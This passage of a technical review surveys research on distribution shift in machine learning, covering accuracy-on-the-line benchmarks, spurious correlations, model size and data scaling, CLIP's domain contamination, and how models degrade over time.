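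Methods designed for distribution shift have rarely beaten ordinary training on these benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods. Koh and colleagues found much the same on WILDS. On tumour detection at a new hospital, ordinary training reached 70.3% accuracy, while three specialised methods reached 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%. The exception was a dataset of online comments, where the specialised methods helped but did not close the performance gap.

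Pretraining on other data sometimes helps more. For photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch. For satellite images, the pretrained networks were more accurate but stayed on the same line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints prepare a network for new camera positions, which matters less for satellite images because they are always taken from above.

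### Where the line breaks

The linear fit was much weaker for the 63 wildlife models trained from scratch, with an *R²* of 0.536. At that value, a typical model's distance from the line is about two-thirds of the overall spread in OOD accuracy, so the held-out score predicts OOD accuracy only roughly.

On the tumour images, held-out accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital had no linear relationship. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

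Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at the same images. They made 1,000 classifiers by taking ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retraining the last layer of each with ten new seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every original network, longer training slightly raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern was clearer in another 24,000 classifiers, trained with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Their accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell.

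Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this falling pattern because of which models they compared. When they plotted the classifiers from all ten networks together, keeping only those trained for ten passes over the data, the pattern disappeared. The remaining classifiers formed a vertical band, with similar held-out accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. An earlier survey by Wenzel and colleagues had found the same kind of band, as well as rising lines, datasets with no clear trend, and flat lines where the shift was so severe that no model did well, but it had found no falling lines.

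Teney and colleagues found that accuracy under shift fell as held-out accuracy rose on four of five further datasets. In one, models sorted the abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects and were then tested on papers from a different period. Another, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence about natural shifts because its creators deliberately reversed the relation between birds and backgrounds. With ordinary training on the tumour images, held-out accuracy varied little, so the trade-off there mostly concerns when to stop training. A developer who stops at the highest held-out score may train for too long.

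Wrong labels can also reverse the relation between held-out and OOD accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on a satellite image dataset that Shi and colleagues had designed so that the region helps to predict the label. With clean labels, OOD accuracy rose with held-out accuracy. They then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, OOD accuracy fell as held-out accuracy rose. Among networks that did not fit every label, OOD accuracy still rose with held-out accuracy, but the relation was weaker than with clean labels.

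Memorising a wrong label forces a model to use features that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a linear classifier predicts "yes" when its score is positive, and the relevant features add 1 to the score of every true "yes". Memorisation has left a weight of 0.01 on each of 300 irrelevant features. On the old data, these features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Together they change the score by about 0.17, which almost never changes the prediction. If a shift lowers each of these features by 0.5, the score falls by 300 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.5, and nearly every true "yes" becomes a "no".

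More data from the same source might not help, because it also gives the model more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised held-out accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

The size of this effect depends on the direction of the shift, as in Miller and colleagues' formula. If the 300 features moved up or down at random, their effects would mostly cancel and the score would change by only about 0.09. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem assumes that, on balance, the shift works against the weights. They argue that some alignment is likely in practice, but a small alignment does damage only when there are many such features or when examples lie close to the boundary. Corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5 is also drastic. The experiments show what can break the line, but they do not show how often ordinary labelling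 mistakes break it.

### Tables of data

Most of these results come from images, where the correct label usually stays the same when conditions change. In tables of data about people, the outcome can change even when the recorded facts don't, because the tables leave out things that affect it. For example, two workers with the same age, job and education may have very different incomes in two places because wages differ, and a model can't tell them apart if the table omits local wages. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of concept shift in tabular data to such missing information, and describes covariate shift as more common in images. It examines 7,650 shifts from one place to another in three datasets, including one on income, and identifies the source data's lack of information about the target as the main difficulty.

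This matters because banks and hospitals often use tabular data for credit scoring and diagnosis. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that researchers studying distribution shift had paid such data little attention, so the evidence for the line is weakest there. Concept shift need not reverse a ranking, however. In Nastl and Hardt's 16 tabular tasks, models that used all the features outperformed those that used only the causal ones, both before and after the shift.

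### What a rising line leaves hidden

It is tempting to read a rising line as proof that models do not depend on spurious correlations. The coloured digits from the previous section show why this would be a mistake. There, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour agrees with it 90% of the time in training. Consider a range of models, each of which follows colour on a random share *f* of images and shape on the rest. If colour agrees with the label *c*% of the time in use, then

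$$\text{held-out accuracy}=75+15f, \qquad \text{accuracy in use}=75+(c-75)f.$$

When *c* is 10, each point of held-out accuracy that a model gains from colour lowers its accuracy in use by 4.3 points. When *c* is 80, each point gained this way raises accuracy in use by a third of a point, and the models fall exactly on a rising line when the two accuracies are plotted, even though nearly all of them rely on colour.

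In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use this to criticize the benchmarks. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model depends on spurious features, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. According to an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the spurious correlation must reverse or become much weaker. Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they audited still have a line, and they call these datasets misspecified, meaning that the datasets do not test what researchers use them to test.

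Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays that showed the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss patients who have not yet been treated. A benchmark built from a new hospital's images will not expose this problem if those images also come mostly from treated patients, because the model will still do well on them.

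The criticism is sound for comparing methods of avoiding spurious correlations, but it does not establish how often such correlations do harm. The audit's result could mean that the benchmarks omit the harmful shifts, or that harmful reversals are uncommon in the data people collect. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend choosing benchmarks without a line, but benchmarks chosen that way could not be used to estimate how often the line fails.

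In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) search OOD test sets from existing benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse. With their method, OODSelect, they choose each group using some models and check it on others. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset.

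The largest group with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower) varied by dataset, from 6% of a set of sketches to nearly half of a set of online comments and 55,000 of 71,433 chest X-rays. The correlation between held-out and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all the X-rays but −0.60 in the selected group. It stayed positive in randomly chosen groups and was near zero in groups of the most frequently misclassified examples, so OODSelect was not simply finding hard cases.

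Better models can do worse on three-quarters of a test set and still do better on the whole set. If a better model loses 1 point on 77% of the X-rays and gains 10 points on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points. The correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently the better models do worse in the larger group, not how much worse they do, so the loss itself may be small.

The cause of this pattern is less certain. Patients in a category of lung-lining conditions made up 68% of the selected group, compared with 61% overall, but most of the datasets lacked these records. Wrong labels could produce some of the pattern, since better models disagree with them more often, but they could hardly account for three-quarters of the X-rays. Because OODSelect needs the correct answers to find the group, a hospital could not use it to identify the affected patients in advance.

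### One OOD test as a guide to another

A developer who distrusts held-out accuracy might add one OOD test and rely on that. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined whether success on one such test predicts success on others. They used language models with up to 32 billion parameters from two families, OPT and OLMo2, and trained them further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Then they tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. These are the average accuracies of the largest model in each family after training on 128 examples from a dataset called SNLI:

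| Test | OPT, 30 billion | OLMo2, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, held-out | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The OPT model performs well on new data from MNLI but no better than chance on PAWS, so a developer who tested it only on MNLI would overestimate how well it handles new data. Which model looks better also depends on the test. OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS, although their held-out scores differ by less than two points.

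Larger and better models tend to do better on every test, which makes the tests look more alike than they are. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues followed each model during training. At each stage, they predicted its OOD scores from its held-out score and recorded how far the actual scores were above or below the predictions. They then checked whether a model that beat its prediction on one OOD test also did so on another. The same two tests could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another, with no clear pattern by model size, family or training data.

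This comparison deliberately covers only fluctuations within single training runs, so a generally better model may still do better on out-of-distribution tests. The experiments also cover only one task, and Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test data in their original training. Still, the raw scores alone are a good reason to use several out-of-distribution tests that resemble the conditions in which a model will be used.

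### How typical are the published drops?

A model may score lower on new data simply because that data is more difficult, so subtracting one score from the other is not a fair measure of the drop caused by the shift. In one WILDS task, models learn to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and are tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some places, which makes the heads harder to pick out, so even a model trained on North American fields might score lower there than a European-trained model does on European fields. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on fields from both regions and tested both models on the same North American images. The second model scored 63.3% and the European-trained one 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points that is due to the training data.

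They could not do this for every dataset, so the gaps do not all measure the same thing:

| Task | Comparison | Scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wheat heads | Training with and without the new region | 63.3% and 49.6% | 13.7 |
| Detecting tumours | Familiar hospitals and a new one | 93.2% and 70.3% | 22.9 |
| Completing computer code | Familiar projects and new ones | 75.4% and 67.9% | 7.5 |
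| Detecting toxic comments | Average and worst group | 92.2% and 56.0% | 36.2 |

The largest gap, for toxic comments, is between a model's average accuracy and its accuracy on comments about the group it handles worst. It shows how far below average a model's accuracy can be for one group, but it does not measure how much average accuracy falls when conditions change.

WILDS included a dataset only if the shift caused a large drop in performance, so none of these gaps is an estimate of what a typical shift does. The requirement makes sense because Koh and colleagues wanted a benchmark on which better methods could show an improvement. They also list real shifts they left out because performance hardly fell, including recognising objects from a car in new locations, predicting where proteins bind to DNA in new types of cell, and judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews by new users or from later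 years.

WILDS includes Amazon reviews under a shift to new reviewers, where accuracy averaged 71.9% but was only 53.8% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. It leaves out the shifts to new product categories and later years, which caused little loss. Accuracy on the same kind of data can therefore drop a lot or hardly at all, depending on what changes and whether the score measures the average or the worst cases.

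## Experiments with larger models and larger training sets

Developers whose models do badly in new conditions often try a larger model or more data. Both usually lower held-out error, but their effect on out-of-distribution error is less clear. Large systems tend to have more parameters than small ones, more training examples, and examples from a wider range of conditions. Experiments that change only one of these at a time produce quite different results.

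### Model size and misleading cues

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that larger models can do worse. One task is to classify celebrities in photographs as blond or not, and few of the blond people in the training data are men. The other, Waterbirds, is to distinguish waterbirds from land birds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. Sagawa and colleagues measured *worst-group error*, the highest error on any combination of label and cue, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. They reweighted the training examples so that all four combinations counted equally.

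| Task | Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Hair colour | Large enough to fit every training image | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Best small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Large enough to fit every training image | 0% | at least 42.4% |

Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large one.

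Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how much a large model has to memorise. In their simulation, a clear but misleading cue agrees with the label in 2,700 of 3,000 training examples, and the feature that really determines the label is noisy. With the noise they chose, a rule based on the real feature gets about 16% of the examples (480) wrong, while a rule based on the cue gets only the 300 exceptions wrong. A large model can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the examples that the rule gets wrong, and the cue leaves fewer to memorise. A small model can't memorise them, and reweighting makes the 300 exceptions count for half the total weight, so the cue has a weighted error of 50% and the real feature is the better choice.

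The best small model in the simulation had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large models. When the exceptions were as common as the other examples, a model that followed the cue had to memorise 1,500 examples, and larger models did better than small ones. Removing examples from the common groups also helped. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, on average and on the worst group.

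Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, got a different result by training without reweighting, as developers must if they don't know which groups matter. Larger models were never clearly worse on the worst group, for images or text. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and a language task. The 152-layer version of one network had about 18% less worst-group error on Waterbirds than the 18-layer version. Size made little difference on the celebrity photographs or for networks trained from scratch.

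The two findings are compatible. Without reweighting, the cue in the simulation is wrong on 10% of examples and the real feature on 16%, so even a small model can lower its training error by relying on the cue. Sagawa and colleagues also found high worst-group error at every size when they trained without reweighting. Reweighting helps small models but largely stops helping once a model can memorise the exceptions, so larger size does harm only where reweighting was helping. Pretrained networks probably improved with size because of what they learned in pretraining, since networks trained from scratch did not improve. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when the groups are unknown. When developers know the groups, training that directly minimises the worst group's error generally works better.

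### Model size when only the inputs change

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington calculate exactly how model size affects error under one kind of covariate shift in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021). The outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The model passes its inputs through a layer of units with fixed random weights and learns only how to combine the units' outputs, so adding units adds parameters.

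One theoretical paper proves that once a model has enough parameters to fit all its training data, adding more does not raise its error after a shift in operating conditions. However, if the shift also changes the overall scale of the inputs, one component of the error can rise with model size. The paper also derives an exact linear relationship between error before and after the shift for unregularised models of different sizes, similar to the one seen in benchmarks. This relationship holds only for models large enough to fit the training data.

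The proof shows that extra parameters need not make a model fragile, even though the bounds that trade complexity against the training window grow with complexity. It covers only inputs with a bell-shaped distribution and one simple kind of network, so it doesn't establish that large models are safe in general.

Restricting the model's form can still help. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, compared an additive model with LightGBM, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. The additive model sums smooth curves that each depend on one input or a pair of inputs, so it can't represent a pattern that requires three inputs together. They removed a connected region of input values from each dataset, trained both models on the rest and tested them inside the gap, keeping the relation between inputs and outcome the same.

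The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. Its average advantage was 0.25 in *R²*, but two datasets account for more than 60% of the total advantage, and the median was 0.12. A plausible explanation is that a decision tree predicts a constant within each box of input values, so it fills a gap in the data with values from the edges, while the additive model's smooth curves continue across it.

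However, the choice of gaps may have favoured the additive model. Dimitriadis and colleagues searched for regions where a simpler model failed, and for most datasets that simpler model predicted from the nearest training examples, much as a decision tree does. They also dropped 18 of the 40 datasets, mostly because neither model could predict the outcome inside the gap. The experiment compares two families of model rather than two sizes, and it does not test the effect of misleading cues.

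### More examples from the same source

In the image benchmarks, adding data from the same source mostly moved models along the line relating held-out accuracy to OOD accuracy. Work on search engines suggests that held-out and OOD performance can also change at different rates as models and training sets grow. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) studied systems that turn queries and documents into lists of numbers and return the documents whose numbers best match the query's. They trained models with 0.5 million to 87 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage, then tested them on searches like those in the training data and on collections from other fields, such as medicine and news.

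Both losses followed the same type of curve as the number of training pairs *n* grew:

$$L(n)=\left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^{\eta}+\delta.$$

Here *D* and η are fitted constants, and δ is a floor that more data from the same source would not lower. For the English data, the floor was 0.05 on familiar searches and 0.08 on unfamiliar ones. Adding data helped more with unfamiliar searches, while adding parameters helped more with familiar ones. A developer who allocates a budget to reduce held-out error would therefore tend to spend too much on parameters and too little on data for unfamiliar searches.

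Liu and colleagues also estimate that improving a leading search model with 7 billion parameters by 10% on both counts would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the data. This estimate is very rough, because a model that size would be some 2,000 times larger than the largest one used to fit the curves.

A chess experiment shows how much can remain wrong after a large increase in data. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained language models with 86 million parameters on records of chess games. Each model then played black against programs that make only legal moves. Some of these programs choose moves at random, and the most dangerous one looks for moves after which the model is likely to reply illegally. For models trained in the usual way on random legal games, these are the shares of games in which the model made an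 illegal move:

| Training games | Random opponent | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 67.3% | 97.2% |

Training on twenty times as much data cut failures against a random opponent by less than a third and hardly affected the result against the strongest opponent. On held-out games, models trained on the largest datasets chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

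A model trained on 16 million games between people looked much better. When play began from openings in the training data, the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in about 39% of games. When Balogh and Jelasity instead began with 30 random legal moves by each side, that rate rose to 86%, and the rate against the random opponent rose from 11% to 50%. They suggest that the model had been keeping games in familiar positions, because people rarely make the strange moves that lead to unfamiliar ones.

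The training data excluded every game of more than 150 moves, and many of the models suddenly became unreliable once play passed that length. Adding millions of shorter games would give such a model no examples of play beyond move 150.

How much data a model needs depends on how close the data are to the new cases. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues tested models that predict the energy with which a compound forms from its elements. In one set of tests, they removed every material containing a particular element, trained the models on the rest and tested them on the removed materials. A neural network scored an *R²* above 0.95 for 85% of the elements in a database of about 146,000 materials, and a simpler model based on decision trees did so for 68%.

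Most of these tests were easier than they sound, because the training data covered the regions around the removed materials well when the model described each element by properties such as electronegativity. Even when trained on only about 1,200 materials made from six neighbouring metals, the simpler model scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on whichever metal was missing, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

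The models did badly, however, on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, which follow chemical patterns that the other elements don't reveal. When most of the test materials lay outside the training data's range, enlarging the training set or training for longer improved predictions little and sometimes made them worse. The errors were partly systematic. The neural network overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so it ranked those compounds better than it predicted their energies.

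### When another source makes things worse

When more data from the same source is not enough, the natural next step is to add data from another. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *When More is Less*, using chest X-rays from four public collections. They trained one network on one hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals, which should favour the network trained on both. They divided these patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and scored each network by its accuracy on its worst group.

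Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses, or 43%. With the total number of images held constant, adding it lowered the score in 51%. Having more images therefore helped somewhat, which partly hid the harm from combining the sources.

The harm comes from differences in how common a disease is. In one hospital's collection, 6.8% of the X-rays are labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.3% in another's. Within either collection, the hospital doesn't help predict which patients are ill, but in the combined data an image from the first hospital is about five times as likely to show pneumonia. The networks can easily identify the hospital from traces in the image, so they can lower their average error by predicting more disease at the first hospital and less at the second. They then miss more of the sick patients at the second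 hospital, where the disease is rare.

In 37 of the 47 cases where the score fell, accuracy rose for the patients whom this shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the others, which is consistent with the network having learned the shortcut. Changing the probability threshold at which the network reports a disease might recover part of the loss without retraining, because accuracy on sick patients depends heavily on that threshold. Removing images until the disease was equally common in both collections often helped, but not always.

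The effect also varied by diagnosis, as adding a hospital's data almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often worsened detection of pneumonia, even though the frequency of both conditions varies between hospitals. An enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network gains less from the shortcut.

### Were the test conditions already in the training data?

The most impressive gains from varied data came with CLIP, a type of image model that learns from captioned pictures on the web. Ordinary ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the newer set of test images, while the original CLIP models, trained on 400 million images, lose about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigates why CLIP models lose less.

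Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the captions and another on the usual labels, using the same images. The network trained on captions was no more robust than the other. The number of images could not explain the gain in robustness either, because more images from the same source only move a model along the line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy under changed conditions. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the greater variety of images.

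That does not show what kind of variety in the training data matters. CLIP also does well on test sets of sketches, paintings and clip art, which researchers had used to test whether a model trained on photographs could recognise objects in another style. CLIP might do well because it was trained on many kinds of photographs, or because it was trained on millions of drawings. In the second case the test conditions are not new to it, a problem that *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) calls *domain contamination*.

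To separate the explanations, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and the like) or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that could sort about 200 million more. They kept only images that the classifiers could sort with 98% precision, which gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. Then they trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of the same total size and tested them on images sorted in the same way:

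| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

On most of the rendition tests, a CLIP model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as one trained on random web images. This ratio stayed much the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap.

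An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and others removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well, which showed that it wasn't just relying on having seen those particular pictures. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images, more than ten million, were renditions, so CLIP had still trained on many examples of the style.

The model did learn something about drawings from photographs, since 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. On unusual photographs, such as objects at odd angles, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as one trained on random web images. Variety among photographs therefore seems to help with new photographs, although the web collection may have contained many odd angles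 too.

Training on sketches makes a model better for someone who wants to classify sketches. It also makes the model's score on a sketch test less reliable as evidence of how the model will handle conditions that are rare or absent on the web. The same doubt applies to the test scores of language models trained on most of the public web.

In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made an existing CLIP model forget DomainNet, a benchmark of images in several visual styles, by training it to treat those images like random noise while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned pictures. Its accuracy was lower than that of a model given only the ordinary training, falling from 67.0% to 53.0% on clip art and from 57.2% to 45.5% on sketches, but only from 52.0% to 48.8% on ImageNet. This fits the contamination argument but is weaker evidence for it, because forgetting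 can damage a model in other ways. Accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%.

Son and colleagues also trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. The more a dataset differed from ImageNet, the less this training helped, with a correlation of −0.76. Their measure of difference combines how the images look with which categories they show. Differences in appearance alone had a correlation of only −0.10, and differences in categories alone −0.61, so unfamiliar categories seem to have reduced the benefit more than unfamiliar styles did.

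### Longer reasoning during training

Developers of language models can also increase how long a model works on each problem during training. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* that this can keep improving out-of-distribution accuracy after held-out accuracy has stopped rising.

In one experiment, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, was trained to find the roots of polynomials. It was rewarded only for correct final answers, and different versions had different limits on their working, from 128 to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on held-out polynomials was highest with a limit of 256 tokens and slightly lower with higher limits. Accuracy on a different task, evaluating expressions with mixed arithmetic operations, kept rising up to the 4,096-token limit. The pattern was the same when every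 version could use 4,096 tokens in the test, so the limit during training caused it.

With the short limits, the model earned almost no reward until its answers suddenly became much shorter. It then learned to give the roots with little working, which was good enough for polynomials but transferred less well to arithmetic.

A second experiment trained a network that applies the same block of computation repeatedly to follow a chain of four references through a sequence of symbols. The visited positions added up to an even number in the training problems and an odd number in the out-of-distribution (OOD) problems. Held-out accuracy was almost perfect with two repetitions, but OOD accuracy kept rising until about 44 repetitions.

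Xue and colleagues give a small mathematical example of how repetition can rule out wrong solutions. Five points, numbered 1 to 5 clockwise, lie in a ring, and the correct rule is to move one place clockwise. The training data show the answers for points 1 to 4. A model that can represent any function can fit these four answers and still give any answer for point 5. But if the model must produce its answer by applying one function six times in a row, it can fit the four answers only by also sending point 5 to 1, which is correct. If point 5 led to 3, 4 or itself, point 1 would need at least two steps of the model's rule to reach a loop. But one step of the rule is six applications of the function, which is enough to carry any of the five points into a loop. If point 5 led to 2, points 2, 3, 4 and 5 would form a single loop of four. No function on these points can produce that loop when applied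 six times, because an even number of applications splits any loop of four into smaller loops.

With seven applications, a wrong answer becomes possible again. The example therefore shows that repetition can rule out some of the solutions with the same held-out error, but it does not show that more repetition is always better. Xue and colleagues also accept that some shortcuts may persist with longer reasoning.

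The polynomial result has another possible explanation. The model could probably do some arithmetic before this training, so the short limits may have damaged that ability and the long ones may have preserved it. Either way, a developer who chose the limit by held-out accuracy would have stopped at 256 tokens and ended up with a model that was worse at arithmetic.

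## Replays of historical data

Anyone with several years of dated records can test how a model performs as time passes without waiting for new data. They pick a past date, train the model only on information available by then, and test it on what happened next. Then they move the date and repeat. In finance this is called a *backtest*.

A hospital that wants to predict how long patients will wait can replay the situation on 1 January 2015 by training a model on the records from 2014 and comparing its predictions with the actual waits in a later month, such as June 2015. If it split both years' records at random instead, patients from the same morning would end up in both the training and test sets, and the model would never be tested on a month missing from its training data.

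A replay can still include later information by accident. For example, governments revise economic figures for years, so a replay of 2008 that uses today's figures for 2008 gives the model information that nobody had at the time.

### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran 20,000 simulated deployments of this kind. Each had a random starting date and a random "age", the time between the end of training and the test. The model always trained on data from the year before the starting date. They divided its mean squared error at that age by its error when new, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

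"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" (Vela et al., 2022) reports tests of four standard types of model (a linear model, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a neural network) on 32 datasets. These covered temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 American airports and the closing prices of 11 stocks. In 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, the model got worse with age. All of the models had performed well at the start, with a cross-validated *R²* between 0.7 and 0.9, and none of the datasets contained an abrupt change in the outcome.

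The decline took several forms. Sometimes the error rose slowly and even fell back for a while, and sometimes it stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network predicted accurately for a year before its errors rose sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Some models kept a reasonable median error but became less predictable as the gap between their better and worse results widened, which a hospital would miss if it tracked only the median.

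Errors could also vary with the seasons. Models of flight delays and patients' waiting times had errors that followed a yearly cycle, although the raw data had no visible seasonal pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher seasonal peaks in its error than one trained on a full year.

How much a given ratio matters depends on how good the model was when new. If the error doubles and the outcome varies as much as before, an *R²* of 0.9 falls to 0.8, which many users could accept, but an *R²* of 0.7 falls to 0.4.

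Vela and colleagues found that some models stayed accurate while the data drifted and others failed while the data looked steady. They conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data, but a fixed model always has the same expected error on the same distribution. If its error rises consistently with age, something about the inputs, the outcome or the relation between them has changed, even if no chart shows it. The findings are therefore a useful warning against relying on charts of the data to decide when to retrain.

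The same change in conditions increases some models' errors more than others'. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data. If it was trained on a year in which a stock never closed above $60, it cannot predict a closing price of $70, whereas a linear model trained on the same data can.

The 91% figure also comes from less varied data than the total of 128 combinations might suggest. Airports and stocks account for 104 of them, and the airports share airlines and storms, just as the stocks share a market. Vela and colleagues don't say how large a rise in error they counted as degradation.

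### Drops over years and decades

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, collected five datasets that span between 6 and 83 years and defined six tasks on them. For each task they trained models on the earlier years, then tested them both on held-out examples from those years and on the later years. These are the scores with ordinary training:

| Task | Held-out, same years | Later years | Drop in points |
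|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photos | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Subject of a scientific paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |

The scores are accuracies, except for deaths in hospital, where the score is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing would score 50% on that measure.

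Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%. The drops in the table are smaller, averaging 11.5 points, or about 15% of the held-out score. The drops also don't always grow with time. Models trained on yearbooks from before 1970 did better on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on photos from 1981 to 1986, perhaps because some older styles had come back.

As with WILDS, these drops can't be taken as typical, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial and gradual drop. They left out a rainfall task on which a model trained on data from October to April scored 46.1% on data from May to August, hardly less than the 47.6% it scored when its training data included those months. They also left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, because the drop was too sudden. The correlation between predicted and measured binding strength was 0.72 with training data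 from all years and 0.36 with data from the earlier years only.

They compared 13 training methods and, as on WILDS, found none consistently better than ordinary training. But the best method for a particular task was not always the one with the best held-out score. One method updated the model year by year, in order, so that the latest years had the most influence. For scientific papers, it scored 51.4% on held-out papers, 2.4 points less than ordinary training, but 50.3% on later papers, 4.4 points more. On satellite images, however, it scored about 10 points less than ordinary training on the later years.

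The results on hospital deaths show the underspecification described earlier. Yao and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds. With ordinary training, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.6 points on held-out patients and 9.0 points on later patients.

### What old data are worth

Models may become less accurate over time because their training data go out of date. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measure how quickly data lose their value. They train a model on old data, test it on current data, and calculate how much current data would have produced an equally good model. They call this amount the *equivalent size* of the old data.

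They applied this to Reddit posts sorted by month. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on each month's text to predict the next word. After about seven years, 100 MB of text was about as useful as 50 MB of current text.

A company may be able to make up for its text being seven years old by using twice as much of it, but Valavi and colleagues prove that adding old data stops helping at some point. Even an unlimited amount of old data can be equivalent to only a finite amount of current data. A model trained on unlimited old text learns exactly how people used to write. Its remaining error comes from the difference between how people wrote then and how they write now, which more old text can't reduce. A model trained on current text doesn't have this error, so with enough data it will outperform the model trained on old text.

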